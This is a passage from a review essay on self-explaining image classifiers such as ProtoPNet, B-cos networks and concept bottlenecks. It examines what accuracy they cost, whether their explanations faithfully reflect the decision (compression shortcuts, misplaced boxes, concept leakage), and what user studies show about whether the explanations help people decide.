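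Willard and colleagues found that prototype networks are very sensitive to their training settings. They used an automated search to find good settings, spending 12 days of GPU time on each design and backbone, and measured similarity by the angle between vectors instead of the distance between them. The ResNet-34 version then reached 74.4% accuracy on uncropped bird images, only 1.6 points below the ordinary network.

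The 66.4% therefore probably reflects how hard ProtoPNet is to train more than any inherent loss of accuracy from using prototypes. Anyone who wants to use such a network still faces that difficulty. Rudin concedes that restricted models are generally harder to optimise and can take considerable computing time and expertise to build.

The k-means head avoids the problem by keeping the trained backbone and replacing only the last step. It loses half a point of accuracy, which is small given that repeated runs of the same network in Chen and colleagues' experiments had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points. But the head compares only whole images. When Boubekki and Clemmensen classified birds by the features at individual positions, accuracy fell to 75.2%, and when they added earlier layers to get finer maps, it fell to 52.8%.

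### How a comparison can mislead

Cropping, which requires someone to locate the bird first, affects accuracy more than the prototype layer does. Chen and colleagues' ProtoPNet with VGG-19 scored 78.0% on cropped birds and 72.7% on full photographs. The two DenseNet versions scored 5.8 and 4.4 points lower on full photographs than on cropped ones. Comparing the ResNet-34 ProtoPNet's cropped score of 79.2% with the ordinary network's uncropped score of 76.0% would make a loss of about three points look like a gain of about three.

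Combining several networks can also hide an accuracy gap. Chen and colleagues added the class scores of three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped bird images, close to the 85.1% of a strong ordinary network. Ordinary networks usually improve when combined too, so a fair comparison would have combined three of them. Using three ProtoPNets also triples the length of the explanation, from ten prototypes per species to thirty.

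A backbone may also have been pretrained on more useful images. Nauta and colleagues compared their ProtoTree with the published ProtoPNet, but ProtoTree used a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal images, while ProtoPNet used a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. Willard and colleagues report that when both designs used a ResNet-50 on uncropped bird images, ProtoTree scored 82.2% and ProtoPNet 81.1%. The change of backbone had raised ProtoPNet's accuracy by almost nine points.

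Willard and colleagues' best network, also built on the iNaturalist ResNet-50, reached 86.4%, while they list an ordinary ResNet-50 at 78.7%. Built-in explanation is unlikely to account for that gap of nearly eight points. They searched for the best settings only for prototype networks, so the ordinary one may simply have had worse training. They also found that choosing the best network on the test images instead of a separate set raised the score from 86.4% to 87.0%, and from 74.4% to 75.3% for the ResNet-34.

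A comparison can make the accuracy cost look smaller by weakening the ordinary network or by favouring the self-explaining one. Böhle and colleagues report that the gap between B-cos and ordinary networks vanishes if the ordinary ones also have no biases, with the B-cos ResNet-50 then 2.4 points ahead. This suggests that much of the loss comes from removing the biases. But a hospital can buy a network with biases, so the cost should be measured against that. In the earlier *B-cos Networks*, a DenseNet-121 matched its ordinary counterpart, at 74.4%, after being trained for longer than the ordinary network.

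### Feature-Align CNN under two recipes

Farvardin and Chapman used a deliberately minimal recipe to train their network, whose final channels are assigned to classes in advance. The recipe left out momentum, which carries part of each training step into the next, and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero to discourage memorising. They trained ResNets with this recipe and with a standard one that included momentum and weight decay.

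| Network | Recipe | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-Align CNN | Minimal | 93.13 | 77.03 | 81.78 |
| Same backbone, without the restrictions | Minimal | 92.97 | 75.07 | 76.98 |
| ResNet-18 | Minimal | 93.57 | 73.96 | 77.74 |
| ResNet-50 | Minimal | 91.50 | 72.45 | 76.76 |
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 94.89 | 77.31 | 83.44 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 94.49 | 78.10 | 82.96 |

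Under the minimal recipe, Feature-Align CNN beat both ResNets on the two harder datasets and came second to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The best ResNet under the standard recipe beat it on every dataset, by one to two points. On the ImageNet classes, switching from the minimal to the standard recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.2 points, more than the difference between any two designs under the minimal recipe.

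The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because the backbone and the recipe are the same. There the restrictions raised accuracy by 4.8 points on the ImageNet classes. Most of that gain came from the fixed pooling head, since a version with damped connections and an ordinary linear head scored only 77.50%. The fixed head has no weights to learn, so it may discourage memorising much as weight decay does. If so, Feature-Align CNN would gain less from the standard recipe than the ResNets did. Farvardin and Chapman didn't train it that way, so the accuracy lost to the restrictions could be zero or several points.

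### Where the cost is small and where it is large

Explaining only the last step barely reduces accuracy, as the results for SoftCAM and the k-means head show. B-cos networks are more impressive because they explain the computation back to the pixels, and a B-cos ResNet-50 with short training still lost only 0.2 points.

On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. This fits Rudin's account, since grading arthritis takes some judgement and the labels are probably noisier than those for chairs. One collection of X-rays isn't enough to confirm that account.

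There is some sign of the Rashomon effect in ordinary photographs too. Willard and colleagues repeated their search, this time optimizing for a combination of accuracy and prototype quality. Their quality score is higher when a network uses few prototypes, matches each one to the same body part every time, and gives stable matches when the image is slightly noisy. For the ResNet-50, the score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, while accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 86.2%. At least among prototype networks, some have much better prototypes than others and are almost equally accurate.

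A network loses more accuracy when a restriction removes information it could have used. A BagNet can't use the arrangement of distant parts of an image, and the label-free bottleneck has to describe 1,000 classes with a fixed list of concepts.

The loss in accuracy also seems to grow as the ordinary network improves. Arya and colleagues converted two versions of ResNet-50 to B-cos networks. The older one rose from 76.1% to 76.5%, helped by the extra training, but the better-trained one fell from 80.9% to 77.3%. The B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny was five points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Böhle and colleagues note that ConvNeXt's designers carefully tuned its training recipe, and they expect B-cos networks to improve with similar effort. Such effort may help, but part of the loss comes from the restriction itself. When they varied only the exponent $B$ in a small network for CIFAR-10,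 accuracy fell from 93.8% at $B = 1.25$ to 92.4% at $B = 2.5$.

None of these studies compares a self-explaining network with one of the best ordinary ones on equal terms. The most accurate convolutional B-cos network in the 2023 study classified 80.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while the best convolutional networks at the time managed about 90%. Much of that difference probably comes from network size and training data, but measuring how much would require giving both kinds of network the same pictures, the same pretraining and the same search for good settings. Willard and colleagues came close to such a comparison with birds, and completing it would have taken only another 12 days of GPU time for each ordinary backbone.

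Even that comparison would miss the benefit that first drew Rudin to readable models, which is that they help people find errors in the data. When her team was predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Correcting the errors that the models helped the team find improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. All the accuracy figures above come from fixed image collections that nobody corrected after reading an explanation.

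## Whether built-in explanations are true to the decision

An explanation can lead someone to an error in the data only if it reports what the network used. Self-explaining networks guarantee this for the final calculation, because they compute the class score from the quantities in the explanation. ProtoPNet adds up weighted similarities, and a concept bottleneck computes the class from its list of concepts. But the reader sees a piece of a photograph or the words "black cap" instead of vectors of 512 numbers, so the explanation is true only if that picture or phrase correctly describes the number behind it.

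### Similar to the network, similar to a person

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether ProtoPNet's comparisons of vectors agree with a reader's comparisons of pictures. They took the usual photographs of 200 bird species, chose 100 of the species at random and applied heavy JPEG compression to the photographs of those species. This compression discards fine detail and leaves traces that people barely notice. They then trained ProtoPNets on the compressed and uncompressed photographs together.

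When a test photograph of an affected species had the same compression, the networks matched its parts to prototypes much as a person would. With the uncompressed original, which looks almost the same, the similarities dropped sharply and different prototypes matched best. With a ResNet-34, overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 46.1%. If the network was still 82.1% accurate on the other 100 species, it recognised only about one in ten birds of the affected species.

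The network had evidently learned to treat traces of compression as a sign of certain species, but its explanations did not show this. They showed one bird's head beside another, so a reader would have assumed that the shape or colour of the head had determined the classification. The same could happen with scans from two hospitals if one hospital compresses its files and also treats sicker patients.

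The explanations were still accurate in a narrow sense, because the prototypes they showed had the highest similarities, and those similarities produced the score. But the pictures could not show why the vectors were close. Dozens of nonlinear layers produce each vector, so an invisible change to the image may move it a long way. In the earlier example, the gull's bill had a squared distance of 0.02 from its prototype and a similarity of 3.93. If removing the compression raised the squared distance to 0.5, the similarity would fall to 1.10, even though the two bills would look just as alike.

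Hoffmann and colleagues largely fixed the problem by compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species. The ResNet-34 version then classified 77.7% of the original photographs correctly, and its similarities were steadier but not completely stable. But a designer has to know about a disturbance to train against it, and these explanations would not have revealed this one. Hoffmann and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately manipulate such explanations without changing the network's answer.

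### The box around the matching part

ProtoPNet places its boxes by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid of similarities, which ignores how far each cell's receptive field extends beyond the pixels beneath it. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

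They compared the enlarged maps with two post-hoc methods that trace a similarity back through the backbone to the pixels. For each map, they removed the highest-ranked pixels in small steps, up to 2% of the photograph, and measured how much of the similarity remained. In a ProtoTree trained on birds, 95% remained on average when they removed the pixels ranked highest by the enlarged map, so those pixels hardly mattered. With prototype relevance propagation, the better of the two tracing methods, 65% remained. The gap was smaller for a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, at 71% against 61%, probably because its photographs were cropped closely around the bird, which makes the bird harder to miss.

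The misplaced boxes made the ProtoTree look worse than it was. According to the enlarged maps, 35.4% of its prototypes showed almost nothing but background. The share was only 0.5% (a single prototype) with relevance propagation and 8.7% with the other tracing method, so the true figure is uncertain but probably far below a third. Nauta and colleagues' green leaf, which looked like a shortcut, may therefore partly result from the way they drew the prototype. Inaccurate boxes can also hide a real shortcut, such as a watermark.

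It is awkward for the idea of a self-explaining network that a post-hoc method gave the more faithful picture.

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) drew a box around the strongest match, then used a program to search for small changes outside the box that would weaken the match. If the match depended only on the contents of the box, changes outside it would have no effect.

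The table gives the results for birds, with a ResNet-34 backbone. "Box moved" is 100% minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, and "match weakened" is the relative fall in similarity. TesNet is a prototype network that compares the directions of vectors rather than the distance between them.

| Network | Box moved | Match weakened | Accuracy before changes | Accuracy after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
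| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% | 81.5% |

Sacha and colleagues tried two repairs, separately and together, and the table shows the best version of each network. One repair covers random rectangles in the training photographs with grey or noise. The other passes each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the matching region blacked out. If $s$ and $\bar{s}$ are the two grids of similarities for a prototype, training adds the penalty

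$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert s - \bar{s} \rVert_2.$$

The second pass lengthens training by about 40%. Neither repair reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs in the versions shown, though ProtoPool's explanations hardly improved.

These figures are for the worst case, because the program searched for the most damaging changes. In an ordinary photograph, the background may have much less influence. The receptive field also matters. With VGG-16, whose receptive field is narrower, the changes weakened ProtoPNet's match by only 7.0%, even without the repairs. In a BagNet, pixels outside a cell's small patch can't affect that cell's evidence.

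Some newer designs still place their boxes by scaling a cell's coordinates up to the size of the photograph. Carretero and colleagues call the patch behind each of OPAL's maxima "the exact evidence" for that channel's contribution. The maximum does come from exactly one cell, but they locate the patch by this scaling.

Vision transformers have the same problem. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested transformers that explain their answers by pointing to parts of the picture. When they made each network process every part separately, using only that part's own patches, accuracy on birds fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. The unfamiliar input may have caused some of the drop, but retraining the networks under the same restriction recovered only some of the lost accuracy. In another test, they replaced a part with a patch of average colour, and existing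 networks still assigned that part 75–95% of its original evidence.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

Named concepts can mislead in a similar way through leakage, when a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. A predicted concept may carry extra information about other concepts, or about the class. In the second case,

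$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $\hat{C}_i$ is the predicted value of concept $i$, $C_i$ is its true value and $Y$ is the class.

Suppose that herring gulls and common terns both have grey wings, so wing colour doesn't distinguish them. A network could still give "grey wings" a value of 0.9 for every gull and 0.8 for every tern. Both values round to "yes", so the concept seems perfectly accurate. But if the last layer computes a herring gull score of 100 × (value − 0.85), every gull gets 5 and every tern gets −5. The network's explanation would then be that a bird is a herring gull because it has grey wings, which doesn't show how it differs from a tern.

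Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of leakage in knee X-rays. They trained bottlenecks with only one of the ten clinical features and compared them with a model that received the radiologists' true rating of that feature. The table gives the typical error in the arthritis grade, and its middle column is for one of the least informative features.

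| Source of the features | One feature | All ten features |
|---|---|---|
| True ratings | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44 | 0.42 |

After joint training, one feature was nearly as useful as all ten for predicting the grade. The true rating of that feature contains far too little information for this, so the network must have used the feature's value to pass on other information about the grade.

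Margeloiu and colleagues also used post-hoc maps to find which pixels affected each concept in the bird bottlenecks. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, even after independent training. They admit that such maps may not suit this purpose, but the result has a plausible explanation. Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels, so a network could predict the wing pattern by first recognising the species.

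Leakage doesn't require joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues removed all the 4s and 5s from a collection of handwritten digits, then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". The right answer was always no. They froze this network and trained a second one to decide from the two predicted probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. The true concepts were useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. Some digits looked more like a 4 than others, and the predicted probabilities reflected this, so the second network could use them to infer the digit.

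Rounding each concept to yes or no removes such fine differences, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry much information about the images. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million possible combinations. A model can therefore make accurate predictions from a long list of concepts even if their names have little to do with the class.

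Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make the network less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures it by ranking concepts according to how strongly they correlate with the class, then training a simple classifier on only the least correlated ones. If the classifier is more accurate with the predicted values of those concepts than with the true values, the predicted values must contain information that the true values lack. The measure averages this gap in accuracy over increasingly long lists of concepts.

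*Measuring What Matters* (2026) instead calculates how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the class than the true ones do. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design called ProbCBM scored 0.108. ECBM, another design, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. Such a network can avoid leakage and still give an explanation that has little to do with its answer.

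*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains networks after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels contain no information about the images or their classes. This test and a second one showed no sign of leakage in the paper's proposed design, but strong leakage in Oikarinen and colleagues' bottleneck without hand labels. The last layer of that bottleneck can pick up information about the class from small differences in the concept values, which helps explain how Schmalwasser and colleagues' networks could find the right class from the wrong concepts.

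The simplest remedy is independent training, because a last stage trained only on true concepts never learns to use the difference between 0.9 and 0.8. However, Koh and colleagues found that it lowers accuracy on birds. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that ordinary training makes a value predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. They add a penalty for information irrelevant to the concept.

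Leakage can also be useful to a designer. If exact concept values predict the class much better than yes-or-no values do, the list may be missing a concept that matters. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that experts could use such differences to find it. Until they find it, the explanation will attribute the missing concept's influence to other concepts on the list.

### How many comparisons settle the answer

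ProtoPNet normally shows a reader only about ten of its comparisons. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, ask whether those comparisons are enough to determine the answer. They illustrate the problem with a network that has five prototypes and distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first bird | Similarity, second bird |
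|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Class score** | | | **emperor 47, royal 115** | **emperor 137, royal 115** |

For both birds, the closest match is the royal beak, with a similarity of 8. An explanation that shows only this match is the same for both birds, but the network classifies the first as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor penguin.

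An abductive latent explanation is a set of similarities that guarantees the prediction. Let $f(\mathbf{v})$ be the grid of vectors for the photograph $\mathbf{v}$, $c$ the predicted class and $\kappa(\mathbf{x})$ the network's answer for any image $\mathbf{x}$. A set $\mathcal{E}$ qualifies if

$$\phi_{\mathcal{E}}\big(f(\mathbf{x}), f(\mathbf{v})\big) \Rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c \quad \text{for every image } \mathbf{x},$$

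where $\phi_{\mathcal{E}}$ means that the image meets the conditions in the set. The simplest version is the one applied earlier to the gull and the tern, which lists similarities from the highest down until the answer is certain. To check a list, the program assumes the worst. It gives unlisted prototypes that favour a rival class the lowest similarity on the list, and those that favour the predicted class a value of zero.

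For the first penguin, listing only the royal beak isn't enough. The unlisted similarities could be as high as 8, so "emperor" could score up to 216 points against 120 for "royal". If the list also includes the emperor neck patch, which has a similarity of 3, the worst case is 81 points for "emperor" and 95 for "royal". Two comparisons are therefore enough, one of which is evidence for "emperor".

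Real networks need far longer lists. For ProtoPNets, Soria and colleagues found an average of 239 similarities for birds, 78 for cats and dogs, and 25 for cars. The average was below ten only for handwritten digits. Lists were longer when the network was wrong than when it was right, averaging 352 versus 217 similarities for birds and 141 versus 12 for cars, so an unusually long list could serve as a warning.

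The follow-up, *Beyond L2* (2026), compares several designs. For birds, the lists averaged 314 similarities for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net, although PIP-Net's lists varied greatly in length. PIP-Net's lists are shorter on average because most of its weights are zero and none are negative, so fewer unlisted prototypes could change the result. Its average is still well above the four or so prototypes that support the predicted species in a typical photograph, because guaranteeing the prediction also requires ruling out the rival species.

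These numbers probably overstate how much a reader needs to know. The worst case may combine similarities that no real photograph could produce, and the researchers didn't prune redundant prototypes before counting. Ten comparisons may therefore give a fair idea of a decision without proving it. The proof also covers only the steps after the backbone, so it can't show that compression made two vectors similar.

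### What each design guarantees

The designs make different promises, and it helps to separate what follows from the arithmetic from what a reader is likely to infer.

| Design | What it guarantees | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation map or SoftCAM | The average of the map's cells is the class score | Which pixels each cell depended on |
| BagNet | Each cell's evidence comes from one small, known patch | Which feature of the patch counted |
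| B-cos network | The pixels' contributions add up to the class score | How the score would change if a pixel changed |
| ProtoPNet | The score is a weighted sum of similarities to stored training patches | Why the patches matched, and which pixels were involved |
| Concept bottleneck | The class depends on the image only through the listed values | Whether each value means what its name says |
| Abductive latent explanation | The listed similarities are enough to fix the answer | Why those similarities were high |

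BagNets and B-cos networks give the firmest guarantees about where in the image the evidence lies, but the reader has to work out what that evidence is. Prototypes and concepts are more informative about what it is, but nothing guarantees that a prototype's picture or a concept's name means what it appears to mean. Only tests can establish that, and a designer has to repeat them for each trained network.

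Defenders of self-explaining networks reply that post-hoc methods are worse. Ji and colleagues object to the computation that post-hoc methods require and doubt that their explanations are faithful. A test on Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network supports the defenders, since the post-hoc method Grad-CAM highlighted objects in an area that could not affect the output. But relevance propagation, which is also post-hoc, located ProtoTree's evidence better than the built-in method did.

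Hoffmann and colleagues criticize prototype explanations but accept that they are generally useful, and say that flaws are easy to spot in pictures of birds. They worry more about medical images, where a doctor may be hoping to learn from the network and can't easily tell when a match is wrong.

A better reply is to build networks that pass the tests. Tomczyk and colleagues did this with a transformer that processes each part of an object separately and allows parts to interact only in pairs. Each term in the class score therefore depends only on the part or pair it represents. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering, to measure how well the explanations predicted the effect of removing a part. Their network scored 0.94, compared with 0.34 for the best of the other part-based designs. It was also more accurate than those designs on average across 11 image collections.

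## Whether the explanations help people

An explanation may correctly predict what happens when a part is removed and still not help the person reading it. Studies of usefulness measure several things that are easy to confuse. A birdwatcher may like an explanation, feel more confident after reading it, be able to predict the network's answers, or identify more birds correctly, for instance by overruling the network when it is wrong.

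If a map shows that a network recognises gulls by the sea behind them, a user can predict that it will call a tern over water a gull. That helps her identify the tern only if she knows what a tern looks like.

### Nineteen experiments with four kinds of explanation

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments with 950 people recruited online, 50 for each experiment. They compared Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network with the built-in explanations of BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, all for classifications of the usual 200 bird species. They hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

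In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With the two kinds of map, they also picked the class they thought the network had chosen. The table gives percentages for the birds.

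| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction when it was right | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Believed the prediction when it was wrong | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Picked the correct class when the network was right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Picked the correct class when the network was wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | – | – |
| Picked the network's choice when it was right | 69.2 | 50.4 | – | – |
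| Picked the network's choice when it was wrong | 53.6 | 30.0 | – | – |

Kim and colleagues concluded that explanations make people trust predictions, even wrong ones. But they had no group that saw predictions without explanations, because with the class names hidden that group would have had nothing to judge. Their results support a weaker claim, that the explanations failed to stop people from believing wrong predictions. The difference between the first two rows is more informative. People believed right predictions more often than wrong ones by about 20 points with ProtoPNet, 18 with BagNet, 5 with Grad-CAM and 3 with ProtoTree.

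The Grad-CAM column also shows that people can predict a network's choice without being able to judge whether it is correct. When the network was wrong, participants identified its choice 53.6% of the time but the correct class only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

BagNet's maps determine the answer exactly, yet participants, who only had to find the reddest of four maps, managed this about half the time at best. The maps for the leading classes look alike, and heat maps are hard to average by eye. People can therefore fail to predict the answer even from a completely faithful explanation.

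Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the new photograph. For ProtoTree, their ratings correlated only 0.06 with the network's scores, consistent with the gap that Hoffmann and colleagues described.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and for hiding the similarity values that prototype networks use. The second objection is fair, since people can't work out which class the network chose without the scores and weights. However, Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations after pilot studies, and even the simplified ProtoPNet experiments took people 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 for Grad-CAM. ProtoTree's low score in the distinction task is also hard to compare with the others, because participants had to answer the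 last two questions in the tree themselves.

### Predicting what the network will do

Tomczyk and colleagues ran a similar test with 33 people, using their transformer that processes each part of a bird separately. Participants correctly predicted its choice 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ProtoViT, 38.4% for Grad-CAM and 33.3% for PDiscoFormer, another part-based transformer. They take this as a sign that faithful explanations make a network's choices easier to predict. The evidence is thin, because they report a significant difference only from PDiscoFormer. PDiscoFormer also had the most faithful explanations of the rival designs, but it helped people least.

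Some evidence suggests that prototypes help people predict failures. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 25 people saw prototype images that explained how a program drove a simulated racing car, while another 25 learned only that it had practised in millions of simulations. The first group was better at anticipating when the program would fail, but was no more confident overall. However, choosing driving actions is a different task from classifying photographs.

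The most realistic study of prediction also concerns driving. In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional published the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, in *Nature*. It explains a motion planner, the part of the system that decides how the car should move, so its results are only indirect evidence about image classifiers. CW-Net displays concepts such as "close to cyclist" while the car is driving. Momchil Tomov, who works at Motional and helped to lead the research, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the planner's final step acts only on these concepts, which makes the explanation built-in, much as in a concept bottleneck.

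*System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the explanations helped safety drivers predict the car's behaviour more accurately in tests on a private track. A larger simulation study with non-experts had similar results. In one case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding as if a stopped vehicle were ahead.

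In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. A separate safety system had done the braking, so the driver was right to become more cautious. Only the explanation gave the driver a reason to doubt that the car was safe, and the correct prediction about the planner led to a better decision.

The concept names still need checking. "Approaching stopped vehicle" was active on an empty road, so it may respond to something other than vehicles. A driver can use the concept to predict that the car will stop, even without knowing what activated it.

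### Deciding with and without the explanation

To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers need to compare people who see the prediction and the explanation with people who see only the prediction. Otherwise, a doctor who does better with the explanation may just be copying the network's prediction.

Two recent medical studies made this comparison, each using the same clinicians in every condition. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested SoftCAM's predecessor, a BagNet with sparse evidence maps. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, looked for early damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. In the last condition, they saw up to 12 boxes around the areas with the most evidence.

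In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each condition. A prototype network supplied its own estimates and explanations.

For concepts, the largest study is Bogani, Debole and colleagues' *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). They assigned 705 people to different kinds of support. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent, and 342 told two species of sparrow apart in photographs.

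| Task and explanation | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina: evidence boxes | 61.1% right | 75.8% right | 78.6% right |
| Fetal age: prototypes | 23.5 days' error | 15.7 days' error | 14.3 days' error |
| Emails: concepts | 76% right | 81% right | 83% right |
| Sparrows: concepts | 73% right | 79% right | 82% right |

The prediction accounted for most of the improvement in every row. The explanation added a little each time, but none of the four differences was statistically significant. Explanations may still help slightly, since all four differences were positive and studies with six or ten clinicians could easily miss a small benefit.

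The evidence boxes had a clearer effect on speed. The ophthalmologists took 15.2 seconds per image on their own, 15.9 with the prediction, and 11.7 with both the prediction and the boxes. Practice might explain some of the gain if they worked through the conditions in that order, but they were no faster in the second condition than in the first.

Djoumessi and colleagues also report that explanations helped with difficult cases. For mild disease, accuracy was 48.3% without AI, 61.7% with the prediction and 73.3% with the boxes. Only the boxes gave significantly better accuracy than no AI, but they were not significantly better than the prediction (p = 0.13), so the boxes themselves may not have caused the improvement. The task also suited a BagNet, because early diabetic damage consists of small spots that fit inside its patches. When the network was wrong, its support had no detectable effect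 on the doctors' accuracy, which is more reassuring than the result from *HIVE*.

Clinicians varied widely around the average in how the prototypes affected them. One clinician's agreement with the network's estimates rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without, and nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit. The network's average error was only 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates. They had no training in judging age by eye, which may have made the network's advice unusually useful.

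### Correcting concepts by hand

Bogani and colleagues also let some participants correct the network's six concepts. On the sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones, so they used the feature sensibly.

About a third of them never used it. Without those people, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the prediction, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). Excluding the non-users undermines the random assignment, because people who bother to check concepts may be more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. They suggest that corrections help when people are unsure of the answer but can easily see the concepts, as with the stripes on a sparrow's chest. They also chose photographs in which every concept was clearly visible, and concepts will often be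 harder to see in photographs from a hospital or a forest.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections with 12 people trained in dermatology, using a convolutional network that lists features of skin lesions. The participants' changes mostly made the concepts more accurate, but the network's answers did not improve, unlike in Koh and colleagues' simulations. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. The participants made about half of the changes to see how the network would react, so the study is not a pure test of corrections, but it suggests that the network weighted the concepts differently than a dermatologist would expect.

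Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a network that recognised the cards. Seeing the concepts, such as the player's hand total, raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate network and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Letting people change the concepts brought no significant further gain, but it made them agree with the network more often, which the researchers warn can turn into too much trust.

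### Confidence, trust and preference

People's own reports are a poor guide to how well they use explanations. In the ultrasound study, confidence rose slightly with the explanations, although accuracy did not improve significantly. In the retina study, the doctors were fastest with the boxes, but their confidence did not rise. Kim and colleagues' participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered the rating to 3.5 when they learned their scores.

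Trust doesn't reliably increase either. It did not change significantly in the ultrasound study, and the clinicians ended the study less comfortable with using such algorithms in their own practice. In Bogani and colleagues' study, compared with people who saw only predictions, those who had changed concepts were less inclined to say that the network could outperform a novice. That may be a healthy reaction to seeing its mistakes, though a designer who measured success by trust would count it as a failure.

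However, a user's opinion can indicate whether the explanations help that user. Clinicians who said that the prototypes had helped them tended to be the ones whose estimates had improved (correlation 0.74). With only ten clinicians, the result is tentative, but a hospital could use a short trial to find out who should see the explanations.

Participants in a study by Kim and colleagues said they would choose an ordinary network over one that explained itself only if the ordinary one were more accurate, on average by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses, such as driving. Most self-explaining networks lose less accuracy than that, so these participants would usually have chosen them. But the explanations in the retina and concept studies added only two or three points to people's own accuracy. If a hospital accepted a network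 five points less accurate to get its explanations, it could lose more from the worse predictions than its doctors gained from reading the maps.
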